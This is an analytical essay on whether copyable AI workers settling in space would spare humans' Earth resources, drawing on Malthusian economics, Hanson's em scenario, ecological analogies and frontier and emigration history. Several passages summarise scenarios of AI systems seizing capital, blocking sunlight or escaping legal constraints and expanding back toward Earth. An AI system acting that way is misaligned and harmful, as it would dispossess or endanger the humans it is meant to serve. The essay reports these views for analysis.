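# Would AI expansion into space relieve population pressure on the Earth resources that humans hold?

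## What is Malthusian pressure, and how could AI populations cause it?

Malthusian pressure is the fall in income per person towards subsistence (just enough to cover a worker's upkeep) when a population grows faster than the resources it needs. The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that people multiply faster than farmers can increase the food supply, so poverty eventually limits their numbers.

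Income per head has risen a great deal since then, contrary to Malthus's prediction, but some economists and philosophers expect artificial intelligence to bring the pressure back. An AI worker is software that does a job a person would otherwise do, and whoever holds its file can copy it as fast as factories make computers. If AI workers multiply until land, energy and materials run short, the shortage will affect humans too, since they need those resources to live and own much of what is scarce on Earth. A common reply, the separation view, is that space is vast, so AIs will settle mainly there and leave most of Earth to people. The strength of this reply depends on how well it explains how the pressure builds, how fast it builds, and whom it affects.

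### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus compared the growth of population with the growth of food. In the United States, where food was plentiful, population had doubled in twenty-five years, and he took that as the rate for any people with enough to eat. He assumed that food production could grow by the same fixed amount every twenty-five years, which he thought was far too generous. He estimated that Britain had seven million people and food for seven million. After twenty-five years it would have fourteen million people and food for all of them. After fifty years it would have 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century 112 million people and food for 35 million. The other 77 million would have nothing to eat, so in practice something must stop the population from growing that large. He then did the same calculation for the whole Earth, so that emigration could not be raised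 as an objection.

The check on population works through wages. Population grows before the food supply does, so food that fed seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. Labourers now outnumber jobs, so wages fall while food prices rise. Couples put off marriage, parents struggle to raise children, and population growth stops. Cheap labour meanwhile encourages farmers to hire more workers, cultivate new land and manure existing fields, until the food supply catches up, families are comfortable again and the cycle repeats.

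Economic historians usually write this as a small system of equations. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of births and deaths in Germany from 1730 to 1870, has the standard form, which without its random shocks is:

$$w_t = \alpha_t - \beta p_t$$
$$b_t = c_1 + \gamma w_t$$
$$d_t = c_2 - \delta w_t$$
$$p_t = p_{t-1} + b_{t-1} - d_{t-1}$$

Here $w$ is the logarithm of the real wage, $p$ the logarithm of population, $\alpha$ the level of technology, and $b$ and $d$ the birth and death rates. $\beta$ measures how sharply wages fall as population grows. In an economy with only labour and land, it equals land's share of income. $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly births and deaths respond to wages.

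Setting births equal to deaths gives the wage at which population holds steady, $w^* = (c_2 - c_1)/(\gamma + \delta)$. Technology does not appear in it. A better plough raises the number of people and leaves each of them, eventually, as poor as before. If technology improves without pause, with $\alpha$ rising by $g$ each period, the wage settles somewhat higher:

$$w = w^* + \frac{g}{\beta(\gamma + \delta)}$$

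So people live well above subsistence when progress is fast, when land matters little to output, or when births and deaths respond only weakly to income.

### Why human economies escaped

For centuries, productivity grew too slowly to outpace population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated in *When Did Growth Begin* that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. If land's share of income were a half, population growth of 4% a decade would cancel the gain in income per person from 2% productivity growth. Populations can easily grow that fast with ordinary family sizes. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Technology and incentives* describes the English economy as caught in a Malthusian trap from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century and again throughout the eighteenth. In the nineteenth, population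 and real wages rose together.

Land also came to matter less. English farmers now grow about ten times more food on the same land than their ancestors did, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*, and global yields have tripled in six decades. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) centres its account of industrialisation on machines. Unlike land, machines can be built, so machinery per worker can keep up with a rising population even as acres per worker shrink. Output has since grown much faster than population. The World Economic Forum's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) reports that total output has grown by 300% in Britain and more than 600% worldwide since 1960.

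Malthus was writing at the start of Britain's demographic transition, when death rates drop and birth rates stay high for a time before they fall too. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on the historian's blog ACOUP, mainly objects that he took a burst of growth that each society has gone through only once and assumed it would continue for ever. Experts now expect world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already feed that many. The post adds that even in farming societies, population pressure built so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before the food supply ran short. On this view, Malthus reasoned correctly from premises that turned out to be false.

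The objection is strong against forecasts of human overpopulation, but it rests on facts about humans. A child takes two decades to raise, and richer parents have chosen to have fewer children.

### Workers that can be copied

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), asks what would happen if engineers learned to scan a human brain and run it on a computer before anyone could write equally capable software from scratch. Hanson later called such an emulation an "em". In his example, an em who works as a contract lawyer gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy needs no childhood or law school. She might agree if the copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still earn enough for a life worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay, and copying continues until the wage falls to the least that any capable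 lawyer will accept. Even if most ems refused on principle, the result would hardly change, because copies of the few who agreed would take the work.

Hanson saw two possible limits on how far wages could fall. Ems might decide that copies were not worth making at the going wage, or they might be unable to live on less. He expected the first limit not to last, since lenders would look for capable people with the lowest demands, and those people would soon make up most of the population. Ems would still not become as poor as possible, because selection would favour the lineages that earned the best long-term return on their investments. It would remove comforts that did nothing for productivity and keep those that improved it.

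Two decades later, Hanson (2016) estimated in *The Age of Em* that nearly all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, once about a thousand people had been scanned and engineers had found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Such ems would be poor in the economist's sense, though they need not feel hunger or physical pain. In the equations above, $\gamma$ would be enormous, so the pace of progress that lifted human wages well above subsistence would barely raise an em's.

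The same argument applies to AIs that are not made from brain scans, whatever those AIs want. A company that owns an AI will run another copy whenever the copy's work sells for more than its hardware and electricity cost, and it will stop at the same point as Hanson's lawyer. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the case for software that can replace people in every job, including physical ones. Doubling all workers, tools and land would double output and leave wages unchanged, but nobody can double the land. If output is $Y = AL^aK^bW^c$, where $A$ is technology, $L$ labour, $K$ capital and $W$ land, and the exponents sum to one, then multiplying labour and capital by $\lambda$ with land fixed multiplies the wage by $\lambda^{-c}$. If land's share $c$ is a tenth, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital cuts the wage by about half.

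A doubling of $A$ would offset that, which seems easy for an economy with a thousand times as many researchers, so Epoch AI thinks wages could keep rising for many years after such software arrives. The pessimistic case concerns the long run. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress therefore has to slow eventually, and from then on the inputs in fixed supply will determine the wage.

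AIs also change how far wages can fall. In a human economy, pay cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarce again. Once AIs can do the work, wages can fall to the cost of the hardware, energy and space an AI needs, which may be much less than the cost of a person's food and housing. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain by specialising and trading even when one is better at everything, still guarantees humans some gain from trade, but that gain can be too small to cover their food.

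The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2004 and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, he assumed cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and strong property rights. Under these conditions, human wages are about the price of the substitutes, and all the income goes to capital, including AI. The number of minds would probably grow until resources ran out if new minds received resources from a common pool, but not necessarily if whoever made a copy also had to provide its resources.

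This forecast depends on several conditions. Governments could ban or tax copying. Hanson thought a national ban would only move the work to another country. In his later book he accepts that strong global coordination could succeed, but says it would need surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage. Owners might also limit the number of copies to keep prices high, though this works only while few rivals can offer an equivalent worker. Demand may also run out. If customers want no more of what AIs produce, copying will stop while land is still plentiful. Competition from AIs would still hurt human wage-earners, but rents would not rise.

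Economists disagree about how much machines will compete with people. Tyler Cowen, in a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expected smart machines always to complement human work, with only the kind of worker they complement changing. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines complement workers at first and wages rise with computer productivity, but substitution can later dominate and lower wages. Epoch AI published one author's guess that human wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years and a two-in-three chance within a century. These estimates already allow for protective regulation and for customers who prefer to deal with a person.

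### Who gains and who loses

Malthus observed that farmers and capitalists grew rich on cheap labour while labourers became poorer. Landowners gain through rent, the payment a resource earns because no more of it is available at that price. In the production function above, the thousandfold expansion that halves the wage multiplies land income by about 500. Actual rents would rise less if buyers could find a substitute elsewhere, including in space.

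A person who owns land or shares in AI companies can therefore prosper without a job. Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off, and urged readers to find sources of income besides their own labor before the change came. He conceded that many would not do this and would later demand that politicians fix the problem. A contributor to Econlib reported near-complete agreement with Hanson that humans would keep consuming well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. Both claims are about the average human. A tenant who lives on wages and has no savings faces lower pay and higher rent, and depends on the welfare payments and charity that Epoch AI counts among its reasons for optimism.

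Humans are priced out when rent, food and power cost more than they can pay, even though everyone's property rights remain intact. Epoch AI gives the example of farmland that becomes more valuable as a site for computers, which makes food more expensive.

Owners sell up voluntarily. They accept high offers for their land, mineral rights or shares, and are richer on the day of the sale. Any harm comes later, when they or their heirs have spent the money and cannot afford to buy back in.

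Humans are dispossessed when they lose what they own against their will, through force, fraud or a change in the law. Hanson considered whether ems might refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital. He compared this to short people plotting to kill tall people, which almost never happens because the groups live mixed together and any faction might be the next target. Violence is more common between peoples who live apart, so he advised against banishing ems to space. By his reasoning, sending AIs away could relieve crowding but make war more likely. Epoch AI also does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution.

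Cheap resources from space would help a tenant directly and lower the bids that an owner receives. They might make no difference to someone whose title nobody will enforce.

### The energy available, in doublings

Energy is a convenient measure of how much room AI populations have to grow, because every AI needs it. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts ($2 \times 10^{13}$ watts), or some 2,400 watts per person. At Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Multiplying that by the area of the disc Earth presents to the Sun gives the power Earth intercepts, $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts. Multiplying it by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit gives the Sun's total output, $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts.

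| Energy flow | Watts | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | about 13 |
| Total output of the Sun | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | about 31 |

The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 8,500 times as much energy as humans use, so energy use would match it after about thirteen doublings. Matching the Sun's total output, which is about 2.2 billion times larger, would take about thirty-one more doublings. In a 1960 paper, Freeman Dyson gave Malthusian pressure as the motive for surrounding a star with collectors, though the blog ACOUP treats the paper as satire.

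If an AI worker ran on 100 watts, about what a human body takes in as food, 1% of Earth's sunlight would power 17 trillion of them, some two thousand for every living person. The practical limit on energy use on Earth is well below the total sunlight, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. Past a certain amount, called the waste-heat limit, that heat would warm the planet dangerously.

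How long these doublings take depends on how fast the population or economy grows. At the twenty-five-year doubling time that Malthus used for people, energy use would match Earth's sunlight in 325 years and the Sun's output 775 years after that. With one doubling a year, the two stages would take thirteen and thirty-one years. Hanson describes an em economy that doubles in less than a month, and at that speed thirteen doublings would take about a year. These figures assume that energy use rises in proportion to output. More efficient hardware would lengthen these times, but a population that responds by making more copies would use up some of the energy saved.

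## Why might AIs settle in space and leave Earth to humans?

The separation view starts from the fact that very little of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would realise, as people already had, that most resources are in space. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), the astronomer Martin Rees called the biosphere far from optimal for advanced AI and expected robots to build on the grandest scale in interplanetary and interstellar space.

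Neither of them claimed that humans would therefore keep Earth. That conclusion needs a further argument, which other writers have tried to supply.

### Bardi's treeline

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who writes about resource depletion, argues from ecology in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He begins with an experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause. In 1934 Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. This illustrates the competitive exclusion principle, which states that two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot live together indefinitely. Bardi thinks this explains why only one human species survives out of at least five alive 50,000 years ago. Chimpanzees and bonobos survived because they live in forests in a way that humans don't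 want to copy.

Bardi thinks the same rule applies to AIs, even if no AI wants anything. Developers copy the models that perform well and discard the others, which is enough for selection to operate. People do most of the choosing now, but he expects their influence to weaken as AIs produce training data and evaluate one another. AIs need electricity, which he thinks will come mainly from solar panels, so they would compete for land with humans, who need it for crops. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing living would survive.

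Bardi sees a possible exception in mountains. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude the cold stops trees from moving nutrients properly between roots and leaves, so grass grows there without competition from them. He looks for a similar line beyond which AIs would gain little by expanding. Solar panels do badly in wet tropical forests, where clouds cut the sunlight by 40 to 60%, and also above about 60° latitude, on cloudy coasts and in monsoon regions. They do best in deserts such as the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people have ever lived. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. Since panels and data centres use minerals in limited supply, AIs would put them where each panel produces the most power.

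A solar panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, about seven times the average of roughly 200 that Bardi gives for the best sites on the ground. He raises the ratio to ten or fifteen in practice but doesn't give the calculation. He imagines a ring of satellites in polar orbits, each with panels that power one AI. The AIs might keep some land near the equator, and humans would have the temperate and polar regions.

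Bardi expects AIs to mine whatever ore people have left in the ground, so humans would have to recycle metal from the ruins of their cities. They might return to a purely agricultural society with a smaller population. Bardi does not mention who owns the ore or whether anyone pays for it, so it is unclear whether humans would have sold it to AI companies or been dispossessed.

The comparison with trees also has a weak point. Grass is safe above the treeline because trees cannot grow there, but solar panels work well in Germany and Britain, and Bardi accepts that AIs could build on the cloudier land at lower efficiency. In his account, only the shortage of minerals stops them, and the same shortage leaves humans without metals. If minerals turned out to be plentiful, humans might keep some, but AIs could also build panels on temperate farmland. The farmland would then be safe only if putting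 panels in orbit cost less, as well as giving them more sunlight.

### Earth and space as sites for machines

Many things that make space deadly for people are harmless or helpful to machines. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio point out in their Scientific American article, *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, that electronic minds need no liquid water or atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) described the sunlit vacuum as lethal to organic life but benign for mechanics, electronics and optics.

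On Earth, water and oxygen corrode metal, dust and rain dirty solar panels, and every structure has to support its own weight and withstand wind. A solar collector in orbit faces none of this and can be very thin. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who campaigned for space colonies, argued in testimony reproduced by the National Space Society that factories on Earth can never turn gravity off. A space station, he said, can choose how much gravity it has by spinning at the right speed.

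Space has drawbacks too. Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field block most of the high-energy radiation that damages circuits, so computers in orbit need shielding and spare parts, which add weight. Bardi considers the radiation problem solvable. In *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, archeon (2023) argued that AIs would do better away from Earth. A commenter replied that the Moon's extreme temperature swings are bad for silicon, and archeon agreed but preferred that problem to water, weather and gravity.

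Cooling is harder in space than the cold suggests. A data centre on Earth gives its heat to air or water, but a vacuum has neither, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at temperature $T$ radiates

$$q = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

watts per square metre, where $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ and $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates (1 is perfect). A radiator at 27°C (300 kelvin) with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ gives off about 410 watts from each side, or 830 in all. A square metre of solar panel that converts a quarter of the sunlight supplies 340 watts to the computers, which turn all of it into heat. Each square metre of panel therefore needs about 0.4 square metres of radiator, if the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun and the heat from Earth is small enough to ignore. Running the radiator at 77°C would nearly halve that. So heat does not prevent anyone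 from putting computers in orbit, but the radiators, pipes and pumps are extra mass that a computer on the ground can do without.

The first data centres on Earth get cheap cooling, good desert land and rich ore, but later ones must use worse land and poorer ore, and eventually their combined heat approaches the waste-heat limit. In space the first machines are very expensive, but later ones need not cost more, because sunlight and room to radiate heat stay abundant for a long time. On physical grounds, Earth is therefore the better site for a small AI population and space for a very large one.

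Materials are harder to judge. Geological processes have concentrated Earth's minerals into deposits, but lifting them into space takes a great deal of energy. Bardi lists silicon, aluminium and rare earths on the Moon, iron and nickel in asteroids, and perhaps ore on Mars as alternatives, but says there is too little data to tell whether they would be better.

### An economy that wants other things

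A different argument for separation relies on AIs wanting things that humans do not. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (mkualquiera, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that such an AI would trade and build too fast for people to take part, and in ways they could not understand. The AI would draw in capital that never came back to human markets in a recognisable form. It would also want resources that people have no use for, which the post gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles" because nobody today could know what they are.

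Superintelligent AI would then move to places that suit computers, including orbital platforms and asteroids. Humans would go back to trading food, crafts and care with one another, and it might seem to their descendants that superintelligence had never happened. The post warns against forcing the AI to stay and serve the human economy, because that would make it compete for the things people need.

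Some commenters were not convinced. One asked what would happen if the AI also wanted ordinary resources, since a one-way flow of those would be a loss to humans rather than a separation. The author replied that the asteroid belt, the outer planets and the Sun hold far more of these resources than Earth does. The commenter answered that the ones in space are harder to get when starting from Earth.

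The main objection to the separation view is that Earth's resources are easier to reach, and human experience supports it. People have long known that asteroids are rich in metal, yet mining companies still dig in Australia. In reply, mkualquiera said that space resources were "not that much harder" to reach and that people could make Earth's harder to extract. Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and energy, mkualquiera added, so it would need to be only slightly harder to take apart than everything else.

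That percentage is correct but misleading, because nearly all the rest is in the Sun, which nobody knows how to mine. The main asteroid belt weighs about 3% as much as the Moon and less than a tenth as much as Earth's crust. But a miner could use the whole of a small asteroid, while mines on Earth reach only the top few kilometres. A small amount of metal can also cover a large area as thin sheets. O'Neill calculated that a few large asteroids held enough material for colonies with ten thousand times Earth's land area. Matter in space is probably plentiful enough for the separation view, but that is little evidence of which source an AI company would use first.

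Another commenter doubted that humans would survive until the separation, because an AI that had not yet developed its advanced technology might block out the Sun for a year or ten to increase its computing power. The author accepted this, called the path to the outcome described in the post extremely dangerous, and concluded that it would be best not to build superintelligence at all.

The author also said the model would fail if the AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, if humans held something it could not replace, or if its goals required the things people value. The first case looks likely, since early AIs use the same copper and electricity as people, and the author conceded in the comments that AI and human needs overlap most at the start.

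Another argument is that an AI would lose more by fighting humans for Earth than by collecting the same materials elsewhere. This applies only to war. If an AI's company buys a copper mine from a willing owner, humans lose the metal without any fighting.

### Plans to move heavy industry off Earth

People proposed moving industry into space long before anyone worried about AI populations. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) claimed that engineers could build self-sufficient habitats in space within two decades. In a passage reprinted in *In His Own Words*, he argued that nearly all industrial activity could move away from Earth's fragile biosphere if work began soon. In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) described a colony of 10,000 people that could be in orbit by 1990. Its residents would pay for it by building satellites that supplied solar power to Earth.

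Nobody has built the kind of colony O'Neill proposed. This is stronger evidence against his timetable than against his physics, but it shows that a site can seem better in theory for fifty years without attracting any factories.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, made a similar proposal at a conference in California (Fortune, 2016). Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos thinks that to save the planet we'll need to move* quotes him as saying that if energy use grew by 3% a year, people would have to cover all of Earth's land with solar cells within a few hundred years. His arithmetic is correct. With 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels that convert a fifth of it, the world's land could supply about 300 times the energy humans use now. Growth of 3% a year would reach that limit in about 190 years, and an economy that doubled every year would reach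 it in about eight.

Bezos wanted heavy industry to move off the planet, with Earth kept for homes and light industry. Giant factories in space would make computer chips and send them down to Earth. In 2019 he added rotating space stations of the kind O'Neill had designed, according to Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019). Bezos's proposal is therefore not independent of O'Neill's, and Bezos has a financial interest in selling rockets. Both proposals still support the claim that space suits energy-hungry industry, and that support doesn't depend on what AIs would want.

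Bezos's remarks give less support to the idea that industry would leave Earth by itself. In an earlier interview reported by Digital Trends, he said that Earth was convenient for industry for now and that space would start to become easier in decades, or perhaps a hundred years. He also spoke of zoning, which governments impose. More sunlight in orbit is no reason for a steelmaker to give up a cheap site in Ohio.

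In 1993, Moravec expected that robot companies would do nearly all the work and human voters would live on the taxes. High taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth would push the companies to do their research in space, where a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material to grow into a facility of almost any size. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to give up their legal standing as humans and their right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

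In Moravec's scenario, humans keep Earth because only they can vote. He thought robots could be built to enjoy obeying the law, but he expected machines in space to rewrite themselves and gradually abandon it. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, he described a sphere of machine activity that would eventually expand back towards Earth, and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

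### A better site does not empty the first one

Even if space is the better place for machines, they may not leave Earth. A population that grows by copying can fill both places, unlike a family that moves to a better farm and gives up the old one because it cannot live on both.

The ideal free distribution is a standard model in ecology of how animals choose between a rich patch of food and a poor one. Each animal goes wherever it can eat most. The rich patch fills first, until each animal's share falls to what the poor patch offers, and after that newcomers use both. The number of animals in each patch ends up proportional to the food there.

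If AIs filled the solar system in the same way, in proportion to sunlight, only one in 2.2 billion would be on Earth. At 100 watts each, that would still be 1.7 quadrillion AIs, using all the sunlight that Earth receives. Earth, the poor patch, would be as full relative to its sunlight as the rest of the solar system. Because AIs start from Earth, they would also reach the poor patch first, unlike the animals in the model.

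Space can relieve the pressure only if the next machine is cheaper to put there than on the ground, and this depends on costs. Let $P$ be the cost of a square metre of solar panel on Earth, including batteries for the night, $L$ the cost of the land under it, and $T$ any tax on using it. Let $S$ be the full cost of a square metre of panel in orbit, including the launch and the extra equipment it needs there. If both panels last equally long, the one in orbit collects 6.8 times as much energy, so a builder chooses orbit when

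$$S < 6.8\,(P + L + T)$$

If $S$ is less than $6.8P$, orbit is cheaper even when the land is free. New machines would then go to space, and the old computers on Earth would wear out within years, so no one would have to move them. This is the full separation that Bardi and mkualquiera describe.

If $S$ is higher than that, builders keep using the ground until land becomes too expensive. In an invented example where a panel costs $100 on Earth and $1,000 in orbit, with no tax, builders would choose Earth until land cost about $47 a square metre. Owners could still refuse to sell, but tenants and farmers would have to pay about that much to keep the land they use. Humans without much money would be priced out, even though space held more than enough energy for everyone.

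Humans could also bring about separation by setting the tax $T$ high enough to send builders to orbit before orbit was cheap. Moravec expected his taxes to have this effect, and mkualquiera had it in mind in suggesting that people make Earth's resources harder to extract. A ban would work like an infinite tax. Either policy would require governments that can still enforce their rules on companies much richer than they are, and it would have to apply everywhere, since a country that left its land untaxed would attract the machines.

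## Did earlier frontiers relieve population pressure at home?

According to the separation view, space is a frontier that will draw AIs away from where humans live. Historians have argued for about ninety years over a similar claim about the American West, and economists have measured how the departure of some 50 million Europeans affected wages in the countries they left.

### Turner's safety valve

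In 1890 the US Census Bureau announced that the American frontier had ceased to exist. Three years later the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* that free land and the steady movement of settlers into it explained how the United States had developed. Turner called the frontier "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past" and thought Americans would never again receive such gifts of free land.

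He made the economic claim most directly in a later essay, reproduced in *Frontier Thesis (excerpt)* (2010). He wrote that workers could leave for the frontier whenever eastern employers pressed too hard on labour, and that men would not accept "inferior wages and a permanent position of social subordination" while free land was available.

Historians call the idea that a frontier relieves pressure at home the safety-valve thesis. It claims that people who leave escape low wages and that employers have to pay more to those who stay. Only the second claim bears on whether space would relieve pressure on Earth, but most early tests of the thesis examined the first.

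### Did eastern workers go west?

Ferrie (1997), in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America*, reviews those tests. In 1935 and 1936 Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison searched western newspapers for the names of migrants from a few New England cities. They concluded that urban labourers were too small a part of the movement to detect. Murray Kane argued in 1936 that labourers could not save enough for the journey and did not know how to farm. Clarence Danhof calculated in 1941 that western land was not cheap once a settler had paid to turn it into a farm. In 1945 Fred Shannon argued that far more people were moving from farms to cities than from cities to farms, so the cities were relieving population pressure in the countryside.

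George Murphy and Arnold Zellner in 1958, and Ellen von Nardroff in 1962, shifted the question from whether factory workers went west to whether western settlement raised eastern wages. A farmer's son from Ohio who settled in Iowa might otherwise have competed for a job in Cleveland. The West would therefore have kept eastern wages higher even if no factory worker ever moved there, unless the two regions' markets for labour and goods were completely separate. Ferrie says this view has largely won the debate.

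The argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, and it leaves out immigration. High American wages attracted workers from Europe. Taylor and Williamson (1994), in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*, estimated that American wages in 1910 would have been 12% higher if nobody had immigrated after 1870. Immigration may therefore have offset some or all of the frontier's benefit to eastern workers.

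Ferrie traced 4,938 men from the 1850 census to the 1860 census and defined the frontier as nearly everything west of 90° longitude, a line that passes close to St. Louis and Memphis. Townspeople made up 33% of his sample but only 24% of those who moved to the frontier. Unskilled labourers from cities of 10,000 or more were an exception, as they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to move there than a comparison group of rural craftsmen and clerks. That is a large difference, since only 7.7% of all the men moved there.

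The evidence for that exception is weak, because it rests on 24 labourers and the effect disappeared when Ferrie allowed for how much wealth each man could expect to gain by moving. His evidence on what happened to the migrants is stronger. Their real estate holdings grew about 45% more over the decade than those of similar men who stayed in the East. The men who moved were, on average, those with the poorest prospects in either place, so the frontier seems to have helped people near the bottom economically.

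The help may not have lasted. In a smaller sample for the 1860s, the share of men who moved to the frontier fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. New migrants lost an average of $596 in real estate, compared with a gain of $650 in the decade before, while men who already lived on the frontier in 1860 more than doubled their holdings. The two groups of migrants contain only 16 and 20 men, and the Civil War and the drier land settlers were reaching may have contributed. Still, the pattern is consistent with early arrivals having taken the best places.

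### What emigration did for those who stayed

Europe offers better evidence on the people left behind, because emigration from some countries was very large and historians have wage records from both ends of the voyage. Taylor and Williamson took 17 countries and asked what wages in 1910 would have been if nobody had moved between countries since 1870. They held technology, prices and the stock of capital fixed, so that a change in the number of workers affected wages through one formula:

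$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} = -\frac{1-\theta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $L$ the amount of labour and $\theta$ labour's share of national income. $\sigma$ measures how easily employers can replace labour with land or machines, and their central estimate was 0.62. With that estimate and a labour share of one half, losing a tenth of the workforce raises wages by about 8%.

By this method, wages without emigration would have been 31% lower in Ireland, 23% lower in Italy and 10% lower in Sweden. *Immigration, convergence and history* (2015), a post on Croaking Cassandra, a blog about New Zealand's economy, quotes a slightly different set of the pair's estimates, which shows how many workers had to leave to produce each wage gain.

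| Country | Fall in labour force from emigration, 1870–1910 | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 45% | 32% |
| Italy | 39% | 28% |
| Norway | 24% | 10% |
| Sweden | 20% | 7.5% |

These gains were real, but the outflows that produced them were enormous. Sweden lost a fifth of its workers over forty years, and the resulting rise in wages was no more than about seven years of 1% annual growth would have produced.

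Average income rose much less than wages did. Emigration may have raised income per head by about 10% in Ireland and 2% in Sweden. Most emigrants were young adults, so a country lost more workers than dependants. Taylor and Williamson assumed that emigrants were 1.65 times as likely to work as the average person and 80% as productive as the average worker. If a tenth of the population leaves, the country loses about 13% of its labour. If labour receives half of national income, output falls by 6–7%, income per head rises by about 4%, and wages rise by about 11%. The difference comes out of the incomes of people who own land and capital.

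Studies of single countries broadly agree that emigration raised incomes at home. In a 1985 model of Sweden, emigration had raised wages by 9% and income per head by 2% by 1890. A 1989 study of Norway put the rise in income per head at 6%, compared with Taylor and Williamson's 2%.

Taylor and Williamson's estimates of migration's effect on wages are probably all too high, because they assumed that capital did not move between countries. European investors sent money to the same countries that migrants went to, and some of that money would have gone into factories at home if the workers had stayed. They guessed that this investment offset as much as two-thirds of the effect of migration.

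Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke (1994), in *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914*, tested how much this matters. Ireland's population fell by a third between 1851 and 1911, while real farm wages doubled between 1860 and 1913. They built a model of the Irish economy in 1907–8, with farming, manufacturing and services, and added back the people who would have been there without emigration. They did this once with capital unable to cross borders and once with it free to move wherever returns were highest. The ranges below reflect low and high estimates of how many people would have been there.

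| Ireland in 1907–8 without emigration | Capital cannot move | Capital moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wages | 16–29% lower | 6–11% lower |
| Other wages | 19–34% lower | 6–11% lower |
| Income per head | 13–25% lower | 5–9% lower |
| Rent of land | 50–120% higher | 39–96% higher |

Farm wages grew by 1.07% a year between 1858 and 1908. In the model, they would have grown by between 0.39% and 0.96% a year without emigration, so emigration accounts for between a tenth and nearly two-thirds of the rise. Better farming methods explain part of the rest. Boyer and colleagues also used a simpler comparison of wages and population year by year, which implied that a 1% fall in the male population raised farm wages by more than 3%. They found that figure surprisingly large and put more weight on the model, in which the effect is about a tenth as big.

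The historian Joseph Lee was sceptical of Irish progress for another reason. If the poorest quarter of a population disappears, average income rises even if no one who remains earns more. Boyer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by following the wage for the same job over time. The unskilled building wage rose from 58% of the British level in 1860 to 72% in 1913, while skilled wages stayed at about 90%. Wages caught up where the most workers were leaving. Connor (2019), in *The Cream of the Crop?*, found with early twentieth-century data that illiterate men and farmers' sons were more likely to leave Ireland than skilled and literate men. Gomellini and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Italy and Ireland*, call it "hardly in doubt" that emigration from both countries raised the living standards of those who stayed.

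New land also helped Europeans who never moved. In *Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence*, Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton (1993) name migration and converging commodity prices as the two forces that narrowed wage gaps between 1870 and 1910. Cheaper shipping let a worker in Manchester eat bread made from American wheat, and it reduced what European landowners could charge for their land. Taylor and Williamson report that this trade may account for as much as a third of the narrowing.

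### Do vacated places refill?

The main objection to emigration as a remedy is that the people who stay then have more children. Benjamin Franklin made this argument in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc* (1751). He wrote that people marry more often and earlier when they can easily support a family, and that emigration leaves those who stay with more land and better pay. He compared a well-run nation to a polyp, a small water animal that grows back a limb after losing it.

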